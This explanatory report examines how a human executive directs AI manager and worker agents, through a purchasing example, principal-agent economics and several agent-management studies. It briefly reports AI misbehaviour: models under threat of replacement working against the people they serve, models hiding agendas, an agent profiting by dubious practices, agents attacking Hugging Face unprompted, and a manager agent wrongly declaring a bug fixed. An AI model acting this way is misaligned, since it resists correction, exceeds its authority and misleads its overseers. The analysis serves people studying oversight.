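# People in charge of AI agent organisations: how humans direct AI managers, and how far they can delegate

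## What it means to put a person in charge of AI managers

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI organisation as a group of AI agents that hold different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. The definition excludes systems in which agents compete for resources. Such a group can look like a small firm, in which a person sets a goal, manager agents divide it into tasks, and worker agents carry the tasks out. The person at the top has the familiar job of getting work done through others while seeing only a little of it. But here the others are software, and much of what companies know about supervising staff depends on facts about people.

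### The roles

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without being told each one, using tools such as a web browser or a company's stock records or payment system. Shen and colleagues built a software team out of agents for their experiments. Project-manager agents read a document describing the product, split the work into sub-tasks and sent these to coding agents as tickets. The coding agents wrote the code and asked one another for approval. The project managers are manager agents, which divide a goal into tasks, assign them to other agents or to people, check progress and report upwards. The coders are worker agents, which carry out the tasks that a manager agent or a person assigns.

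The word "agent" also has an older meaning in law and economics, where it refers to anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. A manager agent is both agent and principal, since it serves whoever set its goal and hands work to others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that calls on a specialised medical agent to answer a person's medical question. The chatbot serves the person and is itself a user of the medical agent. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), the ultimate principal in any such chain is always a human, who may be liable for what the AI agents do. This human principal is the person on whose authority the AI organisation acts and who answers for it.

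Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority to decide how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that it also involves responsibility and accountability for the outcome. "Get prices from these three suppliers" delegates almost no authority, while "Find us a supplier" delegates a good deal, perhaps including the right to delegate further. That right matters for a manager agent, whose whole job is to hand work on. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that under the common law, an agent can typically appoint subagents only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal.

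### One order, from goal to report

A hypothetical purchasing department at a firm that makes office chairs has one human executive, five manager agents and a hundred worker agents, twenty to each manager. The executive is the human principal. The first manager agent forecasts demand and watches stock, the second finds suppliers, the third negotiates terms, the fourth places orders and follows deliveries, and the fifth pays invoices.

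One order for gas springs, the cylinders that raise and lower a seat, might run like this:

1. **Goal.** The executive writes: keep the chair line supplied through the autumn, spend as little as possible, and buy only from suppliers that have passed our labour audit. She can reword this at any time, and nobody else in the department can.
2. **Plan.** Worker agents on the stock side forecast that the springs will run out in nine weeks. Their manager agent proposes an order of 8,000. The executive could read the proposal and change the quantity before anything else happens.
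3. **Search.** The supplier manager splits the search by region among its workers. They return thirty names, and it passes on three. The executive could look at the three, or ask about the twenty-seven.
4. **Negotiation.** Workers exchange emails with the three firms. One supplier offers 11% off in return for a two-year contract. The manager agent can settle this itself or pass the question up, which is called escalation. If it passes the question up, the executive decides.
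5. **Commitment.** The ordering manager sends the order, and the firm owes money. Just before this, the executive could approve or refuse.
6. **Delivery and payment.** A worker compares the delivery note with the invoice, and another releases the payment. The executive could hold it.
7. **Report.** The manager agents summarise the result as springs secured, 4% under budget. The executive could accept that, ask for the file behind it, or change the goal for next time.

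Carrying out the order involves all five duties that *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) assigns to a manager agent: structuring the work, assigning it, monitoring it, adapting the plan when circumstances change, and keeping the person informed.

Some of these openings are much more useful to her than others. Tomašev and colleagues class tasks by how reversible their effects are, and they want tighter control over tasks whose effects nobody can undo. They count drafting an email as reversible, but not sending it to an outsider. The executive's last chance to intervene before something irreversible happens may therefore come earlier than step 5. If a worker writes "we expect to order from you every year" during a negotiation, it changes what the supplier believes, even if nobody signs anything.

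### Three positions for the person

The executive can be in the loop, meaning she approves each action before it happens. If the department handles 200 orders a day and she makes a decision at each of steps 2 to 6 for every order, she makes 1,000 decisions a day. In an eight-hour day, she has just under half a minute for each.

The person in charge can also be "on the loop", which means the agents go ahead unless she stops them and her silence counts as consent. She needs a live view of the work and enough time, after noticing a mistake, to stop it before it takes effect.

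Her last option is to set goals and read results, which means she acts only at steps 1 and 7. She still has a lot of power, since she can rewrite the goal, cap the spending or close the arrangement down, but she uses it only before and after the work.

These labels have no settled meaning, so a manager told that a product keeps a "human in the loop" should ask what the seller means. datacraft's *Human oversight* reserves the phrase for human intervention in every decision of an AI system. It uses "human in command" for people who oversee the system and decide when and how to use it. For Masters and colleagues, a person in the loop intervenes in most critical decisions, and a person on the loop keeps control of high-level objectives while the manager agent runs things from moment to moment. Their person on the loop is therefore close to someone who sets goals and reads results.

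Some scales have more levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of grading automation to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their approver does less than the name suggests, because the agent consults this user only when it hits an obstacle or reaches an action that someone has marked as consequential. Their observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Few people today are therefore in the observer's position.

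Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult someone before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow job. So the executive can take a different position for each kind of decision, rather than one for the whole department. She might approve every payment above €50,000, watch the negotiations, and only read the monthly results of the stock forecasts.

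### The principal-agent problem

Outside the loop, she depends on delegates whose work she mostly does not see. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The delegate may know more than the principal and may have different aims. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that supervise other AI agents. The delegate may have hidden information, which is what it knows about itself before the work starts, such as how good it is at reading contracts. It may also take hidden action, which is what it does out of sight after the work starts. The gap in knowledge does no harm if the delegate reports truthfully and wants what the principal wants. When their aims also differ, the result is agency loss, the difference between the outcome the principal intended and the one she gets. In the example,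 the supplier manager knows why it dropped twenty-seven names, and the executive does not. If its instructions were to consider only price, it may have dropped good suppliers.

The supplier manager has to guess about its worker agents, just as the executive has to guess about the supplier manager. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the manager doesn't see what a worker has read in its own window unless the worker reports it.

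Rauba and colleagues think AI agents can pursue goals other than those of the people they serve, and cite simulated settings in which models under threat of replacement worked against those people. Tomašev and colleagues are more reserved. They write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they acknowledge experiments in which models concealed one. The executive can leave this question open, because a badly stated goal is enough to cause agency loss. For example, Kolt describes an agent that runs an online business and makes a profit through ethically dubious practices. Profit is easy to measure, but it is much harder to measure whether the agent avoids such practices.

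### How AI agents differ from employees

Firms have faced the principal-agent problem for as long as they have had staff. Their usual remedies assume that the delegate is human, and AI agents differ from human delegates in several ways.

A firm can copy AI agents. If the chair maker needs fifty more buyers for one week, it can start fifty more and stop them on Friday. It can also learn something about all of them by testing one, which an employer can't do with job applicants. The test has limits, because copies given different prompts (the written instructions that set an agent's role) and different documents will behave differently. The firm can't copy the executive, so every added agent increases the demands on the same person at the top. This is why span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can direct effectively, matters so much here.

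AI agents are also fast. Kolt expects highly capable agents to be costly to monitor, especially at superhuman speed and scale, and quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that finish acting before anyone has the data to intervene. Speed is most a problem for the person on the loop, because a right to stop a payment is of little use if the payment takes a second and the alert takes a minute to read.

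Copies share weaknesses too. Suppose that each of a hundred buyers has a 1% chance of accepting a certain kind of forged audit certificate. On average one buyer accepts it, whether the buyers are people or copies of one AI agent. People with different training and habits make mostly independent mistakes, so ten at once would be very unlikely. With identical copies, there could be a 99% chance that none accepts the certificate and a 1% chance that all hundred do. Real worker agents will fall somewhere between these extremes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that across whole economies, too little diversity among delegates makes failures correlated and can set off a cascade.

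Lastly, an AI agent has no career or legal liability at stake, which removes the kind of incentive that Rauba and colleagues illustrate with a gold mine. The mine's owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Hard work gives a two-in-three chance of a find worth $2,000, slack work gives a one-in-three chance, and a poor result brings $500. On a flat wage the miner slacks, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

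The bonus works because the miner wants money. Kolt doubts that pay would work on AI agents, and reports the objection that making them care about their own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. He adds that AI agents often fail from incompetence, which a bonus does not fix. The threat of a lawsuit or a bad reference does not deter a software purchasing agent either, because it is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement, the standard American summary of the common law of agency, requires an agent to be a person or a body that can hold rights and incur obligations. Of the economists' remedies, that leaves mainly screening and monitoring, both of which take up the executive's time.

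### How common such arrangements are

In the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, August 2026), 40% of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said that their organisation was scaling AI agents in one or more functions, up from 27% the year before. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports much lower figures within any single function: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

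These are employees' and executives' own accounts of their firms. McKinsey also defines an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself, which covers a single invoice-checker as well as a full hierarchy of agents. The 40% is therefore the share of firms scaling agents, and an unknown number of those have agents managing other agents. A Financial Times column that The Irish Times carried in 2026 is closer to the chair maker's case. In it, an executive described agents that forecast demand for thousands of products and monitor stock. For now, the people who had always done this work still had their jobs.

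How far someone in that executive's position can delegate depends on three things: what people must decide however good the agents become, what they can know about work they did not watch, and how much of their attention oversight takes, including the fixed amount it needs however much or little the agents do.

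## What a manager agent does, and how well it does it

The chair maker's executive writes one sentence about supply, cost and labour audits. A hundred worker agents need much more specific instructions, and new ones whenever a delivery is late or a price changes. Manager agents write those instructions, and the executive can delegate only as much as they do well.

### From a goal to a finished order

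Masters and colleagues describe the manager agent's work as building and maintaining a task graph. Each node is a task, and an arrow from one task to another means that the second has to wait for the first. In the order for gas springs, one arrow runs from the forecast to the choice of quantity, and another from the negotiation to the purchase order. No arrows connect the searches in different regions, so workers can do them all at once. Masters and colleagues regard building the graph as the bottleneck, because everything later relies on it. For example, if the manager agent leaves out a task for checking labour audits, no worker will check them.

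Next, the manager agent assigns the tasks according to each worker's skills, availability and cost. Masters and colleagues advise against routing approvals and sign-offs the same way as ordinary tasks.

The manager agent monitors the work as it runs. It can list which tasks are waiting or finished, open one to read its output, or message a worker. If something goes wrong, it revises the graph by splitting a task, rewording the instructions, removing work that no longer matters or adding a missing step. In one example from Masters and colleagues, a team is writing a quarterly report, and the version customised for a client fails a check. The manager agent stops the work and looks for another way to finish it.

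The manager agent also reports to the person who set the goal, asks her about trade-offs, and can propose ending the job. At every moment it picks one action from the whole list, which includes doing nothing, so it can repeat actions and take them in any order.

### The formal model

Masters and colleagues model this work as a partially observable stochastic game. In such a game, several decision-makers act, each possibly with its own aims. Chance affects what happens (stochastic), and nobody sees everything (partially observable). The game has seven parts, written ⟨I, S, b⁰, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩, where the subscript i stands for any one decision-maker.

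| Part | Meaning | In the purchasing department |
|---|---|---|
| I | The decision-makers | A manager agent and its twenty workers |
| S | The possible states of the whole job | Which tasks are done, who is free, what the emails contain |
| b⁰ | The probability of each starting state | How much stock there is likely to be when the goal arrives |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to each decision-maker | The manager agent can split a task; a worker can email a supplier |
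| Oᵢ | What each one can observe | A worker sees its own negotiation but not the others |
| P | The probability of each next state, and of what everyone then observes, given the current state and everyone's actions | How likely a supplier is to reply this week |
| Rᵢ | The reward, a score that each one tries to raise | The manager agent scores well if springs arrive on time and within budget |

A state has five components: the task graph, the workers, the messages, the documents and other outputs, and the weights that the executive puts on things like cost, speed and quality. The manager agent's reward depends on those weights, but the agent may not be able to observe them, in which case it has to infer them from what the executive writes and corrects. The weights can also change partway through, for instance if she cares most about price in the first week and most about speed once stock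 runs low.

The model also has hard constraints, which must always hold, and soft constraints, which the team can break at a penalty. For the chair maker, the labour audit would be a hard constraint, and the budget might be a soft one.

If everyone in the game has the same reward, the problem is purely cooperative and simpler. Masters and colleagues keep the general version because a worker may put its own task ahead of the whole job. For example, a worker rewarded for closing negotiations quickly might accept a poor price. The manager agent's best plan then depends on how the workers behave. One solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no decision-maker gains by deviating alone. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on past observations.) Some equilibria are worse than others for everybody, so the researchers look for one that is also Pareto-optimal, meaning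 no other set of policies would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

The managers in the experiments are language models with a list of actions, and they do not calculate any such equilibrium. The formal model precisely defines the problem they face.

### GPT-5 as a manager

Masters and colleagues tested managers built on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a simulator with 20 workflows, including a bank's licence application, a product recall and the launch of an airline route. The workers were AI agents and simulated people. They ran each workflow five times and limited the manager to 100 actions per run.

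The study compared three managers. The first reasoned step by step and could choose any action at each point. The second read the task graph at the start, assigned each task to the most suitable worker and then left the team alone. The third was a baseline that had to take a random action each time, with GPT-5 filling in only the details.

The main measure was goal completion, on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model judged whether the team had produced each workflow's 10 to 25 deliverables, which were worth more points if they mattered more to the business. The step-by-step manager averaged 0.313 and the random one 0.135, while the manager that assigned everything at the start reached 0.502. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm.

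The step-by-step manager scored highest on following constraints, at 0.589, compared with 0.475 for the manager that assigned everything at once and 0.432 for the one that acted at random. A run scored zero if it broke any hard constraint, and otherwise lost points for each soft constraint it broke.

The step-by-step manager was also slow, averaging 46.9 simulated hours per workflow, mostly because tasks had to wait for human workers to finish earlier ones. Assigning everything at once was faster in 16 of the 20 workflows, and saved 82.9 hours in a marketing campaign. The random manager took only 2.7 hours, but it completed none of its generated tasks.

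The best approach depended on the kind of work. In workflows with many tasks to carry out, such as marketing campaigns, the manager that assigned everything at once scored 0.373 higher on goals than the step-by-step manager. In workflows built around documents and audits, such as contract negotiation, the step-by-step manager kept to the constraints better. A purchasing department does both kinds of work, so an executive who measured only finished orders might choose the manager that is worse at complying with the labour audit.

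Masters and colleagues also ran the step-by-step manager on an older model, GPT-4.1. GPT-5 split tasks 14.5 times as often and added 26 times as many dependencies, while GPT-4.1 sent more than twice as many messages. GPT-5 completed more of its goals but was no better at keeping to constraints or dealing with the person in charge. The extra dependencies may explain some of GPT-5's slowness, since each one makes a task wait for another to finish.

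### When a manager is worth having

Those scores depend on a language model's judgement of simulated work. Fixing software bugs is a more objective test, because a fix either passes a project's tests or fails them. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) used 200 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The strong model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the weak one was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

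The manager could read and write text but could not open the code. It read the bug report and sent workers two or three questions, such as where a certain function was and how it handled default values. The workers reported back. The manager then wrote a plan, a worker carried it out, and the manager approved the result or asked for changes, for up to three rounds. Liu estimates cost in tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process and providers usually charge for.

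| Set-up | Solved | Strong-model tokens per problem | Weak-model tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker | 62% of 200 | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong agent alone | 60% of 200 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Strong reviewer, weak worker | 53% of 199 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak agent alone | 51% of 200; 44% of a 50-problem subset | 0 | 15,000 |
| Weak manager, weak worker | 42% of the same 50 | 0 | 75,000 |

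The strong manager with a weak worker did about as well as the strong agent alone, since the difference between 62% and 60% is four problems. The pair's advantage was lower cost, because it used about a fifth as many of the expensive tokens. The manager clearly helped the weak worker, which solved 23 more problems with the manager than without it.

Most of that help came from directing the work. When the strong model only reviewed what the worker had done, the success rate was just two percentage points higher than for the worker alone. This is a reason for caution about adding an AI reviewer at the end to save money, and about using AI to check AI more generally.

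Liu concludes from the last row of the table that a management layer does harm when the manager is no more capable than the worker. The evidence for harm is thin, because the scores of 42% and 44% differ by only one problem out of 50, and Liu warns that identical set-ups can differ by ten points on subsets this small. But adding the weak manager used five times as many tokens with no visible benefit. The manager wrote plausible plans that named nonexistent files, and the worker followed them.

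Even the strong manager needed a tightly designed process. When Liu let it open the code in early trials, it stopped delegating and declared that the bug was already fixed. In another trial, it created 317 questions for a single bug and crashed the system. Results also depended on how much freedom it gave workers. On 50 problems, workers solved 52% when they had to follow the plan exactly, 54% when they could always use their own judgement, and 64% when they had freedom on the first attempt and exact corrections after that.

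A management layer therefore seems to help when the manager is better than its workers at working out what to do, and when it can shape the work before they start. It is a waste on simple bugs, where the worker could begin editing at once. It also has trouble with problems that appear only during the work, because the manager plans from summaries. One fix needed an extra parameter that was in none of the reports, and succeeded only when the worker added it unprompted. The manager does not always need to be more capable than its workers, however. Liu cites work by Khattab and colleagues in which weak managers with strong workers beat uniform teams by 31% on some tests.

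Newer models have overtaken all the models in these experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a manager agent can do in late 2026. The comparison between set-ups is more likely to still hold, although a manager has less to add as workers improve.

### A chief executive for a vending machine

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a manager agent in a small but real business. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an agent named Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money at first, partly because staff could talk it into discounts. In the second phase, Anthropic put Claudius under a chief-executive agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests.

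Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But Seymour Cash, the chief executive, refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts because they give up the whole price. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Seymour Cash.

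Anthropic changed many other things during the same months, including the underlying model and the tools, so nobody can isolate the manager's effect. Anthropic thinks the more useful changes were a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and a separate agent for custom clothing, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. It attributes the chief executive's failure to both agents running on the same model and sharing many blind spots. For instance, when a staff member proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another person pointed out that American law bans such contracts.

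Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs went from the vending machine to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Lichtenberg describes the original idea as a business with no human input. Anthropic says the agents still needed a lot of human help with stocking the shelves and getting out of trouble with customers.

### Models that organise themselves

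In all these cases people designed the organisation, including who managed whom and what each agent could do. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, described in *The Shape of the Thing* a new era of managing AIs rather than working with them. He had long expected that people would have to construct teams of agents carefully, much as they build a company, but by October he had written in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he was wrong.

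Mollick's argument starts from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, which is that general learning with more computing power tends to beat rules that people design by hand. People once wrote elaborate prompts that led a model through a task step by step, but newer models got better at planning the steps themselves. Mollick thinks the same is now happening to the organisation chart. He adds that much of management exists because people have their own ambitions, hoard information and need time and effort to communicate, and that agents have far fewer of these problems.

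Mollick's main example is OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and changed direction once. Its Codex system passed the best ideas between groups, and the agents organised the rest. On a smaller scale, Mollick asked Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to brainstorm and choose a topic for his newsletter. Codex started three agents at first, then thirteen when he described three teams in a few sentences.

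These examples show that current models can form teams, but not how often such teams succeed or whether fewer agents would have done as well. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising agents more systematically, in more than 20,000 runs with groups of 4 to 256 agents. In one arrangement, a coordinator gave every agent a role at the start. In another, agents worked in a fixed order, read what earlier agents had finished, and chose their own roles or sat out. The fixed order beat the coordinator by 14% on quality in groups of sixteen agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a smaller trial with an older model, it beat complete freedom, in which all agents chose their roles at once, by 44%. Agents that chose at once often duplicated one another's roles.

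This partly supports Mollick, since agents did better when they chose their own roles. But a person had still chosen the order in which they worked, and the coordinator had no chance to revise its plan. Choosing roles also helped only some models. Compared with fixed roles, Dochkina found that it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% but lowered the score of GLM-5, an open-source model, by 9.6%. A language model assigned these scores, so they show only how another AI rated the answers.

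*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can build and run its own team. Ten models acted as managers on eight kinds of task, such as filling in a table from web searches or finding the cause of a computer failure. Each manager decided which worker agents to create, but could not use tools or do the tasks itself. GPT-5.4 had the best average score, 50.49 out of 100, but scored only about 10 on finding the causes of failures. Running more agents at once did not reliably save more time. Across the models, the weakest skill was combining the workers' results into one answer. This weakness is serious for the chair maker's executive, who often reads only the combined answer.

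Managers are likely to get better at directing other agents, because developers have started to train them for it. In March 2026, Liu said that models hadn't been trained to direct others because they had learned to work alone. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging one another. So the self-organisation that surprised Mollick did not appear spontaneously. *E³-Orch* (2026) trained a manager by rewarding it for good results, low cost and complete plans, and this manager outperformed the alternatives tested on seven benchmarks.

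### What remains for the person

If agents can organise themselves, the person in charge no longer has to draw up the organisation chart, but she still has to choose the goal and decide whether the result is good enough. People chose the problems in the Navier–Stokes project, and Mollick told the agents in his brainstorming task to judge ideas for accuracy and interest to readers.

She also has to decide which work to delegate. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, from early 2026, gives three quantities to weigh: how long the task would take her, how likely the AI is to produce something acceptable on each attempt, and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate an attempt. Suppose a supplier comparison would take her an hour, and each attempt by the agents takes fifteen minutes to request, wait for and evaluate. If attempts succeed independently, delegation saves time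 on average if more than one in four is acceptable. Better self-organisation raises the chance of success, but she still spends time evaluating each attempt.

Mollick is unsure how far his argument extends, because he does not know how well self-organising agents handle the long, unglamorous work that fills most of an organisation's time. Purchasing is mostly work of that kind. Agents can also organise themselves to do something nobody wanted. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams without being prompted and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mollick concludes that the principal-agent problem is increasingly between the whole group of agents and the people it is supposed to serve. A manager agent can also lose constraints, including ethical ones, when it turns a goal into tasks.

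Another problem is fitting agents into a firm full of people. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick describes adding Anthropic's Claude to his own team's chat channels. Nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a colleague or a coordinator, and it took orders from everyone, with confusing results. The chair maker could easily have the same trouble. If the head of production tells a purchasing agent to buy extra springs and the head of finance tells it to stop spending, the agent may be able to plan either course well, but someone at the firm has to decide whose instruction it should follow.

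## Which decisions have to come from people

When the head of production wants more springs and the head of finance wants to stop spending, part of their disagreement is about facts, such as how many chairs the firm will sell in November. A good forecast could settle that part. They might still disagree afterwards about whether an idle assembly line is worse than an overdraft.

### Facts and values in the same decision

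Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) divides the premises of a decision into factual premises, which describe the world, and value premises, which are goals and moral or legal limits. Simon defined values as "ought's, however certain" and facts as "is'es, however conjectural" (quoted in Simonsen, *Herbert A. Simon*, 1994). A guess about what will happen in November is therefore a factual premise even if it is wild, and a goal is a value premise even if everyone in the firm shares it.

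Simon breaks a rational decision into three steps: list the options, work out what would follow from each, and compare the results. Suppose the chair maker can order 4,000 extra gas springs. Storage and interest would cost €5,000, and the chance of running out would fall from 10% to 2%. Running out would cost €50,000 in lost profit, so the extra springs would save €4,000 on average, €1,000 less than they cost. If only profit matters, the firm should not buy them. But running out would also send forty assembly workers home for a week without pay. Someone has to decide whether reducing that risk is worth €1,000.

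Better prediction helps to list the options and work out their results. It could replace the 10% with a more accurate figure, and it might remove the dilemma by showing that the springs will last. But it cannot determine how much the workers' lost pay should count against the firm's money. Efficiency, which for Simon means getting the most of what one wants at a given cost, does not determine this either. Simonsen quotes him as writing that efficiency "neither solves nor avoids" the problem of comparing values. Logic is not enough either. Simon argues, in a passage quoted in Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024), that reasoning about what to do can start only from values and facts, and that any attempt to justify these by logic relies on further values and facts that someone has assumed.

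A normative decision is about what to pursue or trade off, and facts alone cannot settle it. Few decisions are purely normative or purely technical. Simon arranges aims in a hierarchy, where each aim serves a higher one. Buying only from audited suppliers is an end for the supplier manager, but for the executive it is a means of keeping factory workers safe. Simon admits that this hierarchy does not fully separate facts from values. *Are proverbs really so bad?* reports that critics also blame logical positivism, the philosophy behind his distinction, for making scholars of public administration ignore questions of value. But people can use the distinction without ignoring those questions, and it shows someone who directs AI agents which part of a decision she cannot get from a forecast.

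In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss who should decide last in a firm that uses AI agents, without distinguishing normative decisions from technical ones. They describe a model by Zhong in which people and AI agents handle a decision in turn, and each may correct errors or introduce new ones. In this model, whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. For example, if an accountant corrects 30% of wrong payments and introduces errors into 5% of right ones, her ratio is 6. An agent that corrects 60% and introduces errors into 4% has a ratio of 15, so it should check the payments after her. Hadfield and Koh think people will probably make the final decision for now, but they do not think this is inevitable.

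Zhong's model covers choices where everyone knows the right action and the risk is in carrying it out, such as matching an invoice to a delivery note. It doesn't cover deciding whether to pay a struggling supplier early, because nobody can calculate an error rate until someone has decided what would be a mistake. Hadfield and Koh nearly make this point when they ask how effects on outsiders bear on what counts as an "error".

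### Why no instruction covers every case

The executive cannot write down her values so completely that the agents never need to ask. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on the economics of contracts between people to explain why. An ideal contract would fix the reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts have gaps, because the parties cannot foresee everything, cannot describe some things precisely enough for a court to check, or do not think the drafting is worth the cost. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose until they know more. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop.

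Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that instructions to AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and that better engineering will not remove them. For example, the chair maker's rule about labour audits does not cover a supplier that passes its audit in March and then hands half its work to an unaudited workshop in June.

People cope with such gaps because their contracts have implied terms as well as written ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her path, she walks round it, even though nobody has mentioned vases, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that is rewarded for moving boxes and never penalised knocks the vase over. The right action also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, perhaps nobody cares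 about the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what the surrounding community would condemn, rather than systems with a fixed list of norms built in.

Agents built on language models are probably much better at this than the robot, because they learned from a vast amount of writing about how people behave. But Hadfield and Koh still consider it an open question how to build agents that use shared norms to fill gaps as people do. The two agents that ran Anthropic's office shop failed to apply a legal norm when they were ready to agree to the onion contract. Sometimes norms conflict or don't cover the case. Someone then needs the authority to decide what happens, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out.

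### If a model could predict her choices

The decision-maker may not have to be a person. Suppose a model has studied five years of an executive's emails and decisions, and now predicts her choices correctly 95% of the time. A decision might still have to be hers for three reasons: only she knows what she wants, only she has the right to choose, and someone has to answer for the result. Good predictions weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

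The claim they weaken most is that only she knows what she wants. A model that predicts her well captures much of that knowledge, and asking her about the thousandth routine order would waste her time. The best reply is that some of the knowledge does not exist yet. Simon pointed out that people have to imagine how they will value future outcomes, and do so imperfectly. If the firm has never had to choose between a loyal supplier and a cheaper one, the executive may not know what she thinks until she faces the choice, and her record gives the model little evidence to predict it.

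Small errors also add up. If the model gets each of her choices right 95% of the time, it will get all the choices right in a plan that depends on twenty of them only 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Hadfield and Koh report a result by Liang about AI "clones" that look for partners on people's behalf. When enough characteristics matter, even slightly inaccurate clones searching an unlimited pool find worse matches than a person who meets just two candidates. But as the executive's record grows, fewer questions will be new, so her private knowledge will justify keeping fewer decisions.

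The argument from authority holds up better. A deputy may be certain that his boss would sign a contract, but he still cannot sign it unless she has given him the right to. A prediction that she would agree is evidence about her choice, but it does not give anyone permission to act. Prediction also depends on her continuing to choose. If agents make the decisions by forecasting her views, the record of past decisions soon consists of their own, and it becomes hard to tell whether she would still agree.

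She can still delegate authority. Once the model has done well, she might authorise it to approve any order under €10,000 that it predicts she would approve. But she has to grant that authority, set the limit and decide whether to withdraw it herself, because otherwise the model would be setting its own powers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic result that seems to support delegating more. When a contract leaves some decisions unspecified, joint profit is highest if control belongs to the party whose unspecified decisions affect profit most. In some businesses, that party might one day be the AI agent. But the result takes profit as the aim, and whether to run a firm for profit alone is a normative decision.

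An executive can also lose authority without giving it away. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the capacity to carry it out. An executive who approves everything the model suggests because she no longer knows enough to disagree still has formal authority but very little real authority.

Even if a model could predict an executive's choices perfectly, that would hardly weaken the argument that someone must answer for the result. The model cannot lose its job when a supplier's workers are hurt, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the outside penalties that hold people to unwritten terms seem hard to transfer to AI. However, executives already answer for thousands of decisions by staff they have never met, so a person can answer for a decision without making it, as long as they have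 some power over it. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid, which complicates the legal duties of anyone who runs agents.

Authority is therefore the strongest of these reasons for keeping a decision with a person. It applies most clearly to decisions about what the agents may do.

### Value choices far from the top

One of Simon's examples suggests that an executive can't set all the values and leave her agents only to find the facts, because some value choices come up below her level. A park foreman decides about cutting grass, planting and repairing roads. He needs facts about budgets and methods, and also standards for how the park should look and what people should be able to do there.

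Suppose the chair maker's executive tells her department to cut costs by 10%. She has made one value choice by putting savings ahead of other aims, but she has left several others open, and worker agents will meet them first:

- **Working conditions.** A worker agent is negotiating with a supplier, which offers 12% off if it can move the work to a subcontractor. The supplier has passed the labour audit, but nobody has audited the subcontractor.
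- **Late payment.** Another worker agent could pay €1 million of invoices sixty days late. At 6% interest, the firm would save almost €10,000. A small supplier might be unable to pay its own staff on time.
- **Quality.** A third is comparing springs. One model is €0.50 cheaper, which saves €4,000 on an order of 8,000, but it lasts half as long and will tend to fail just after the chair's warranty ends.

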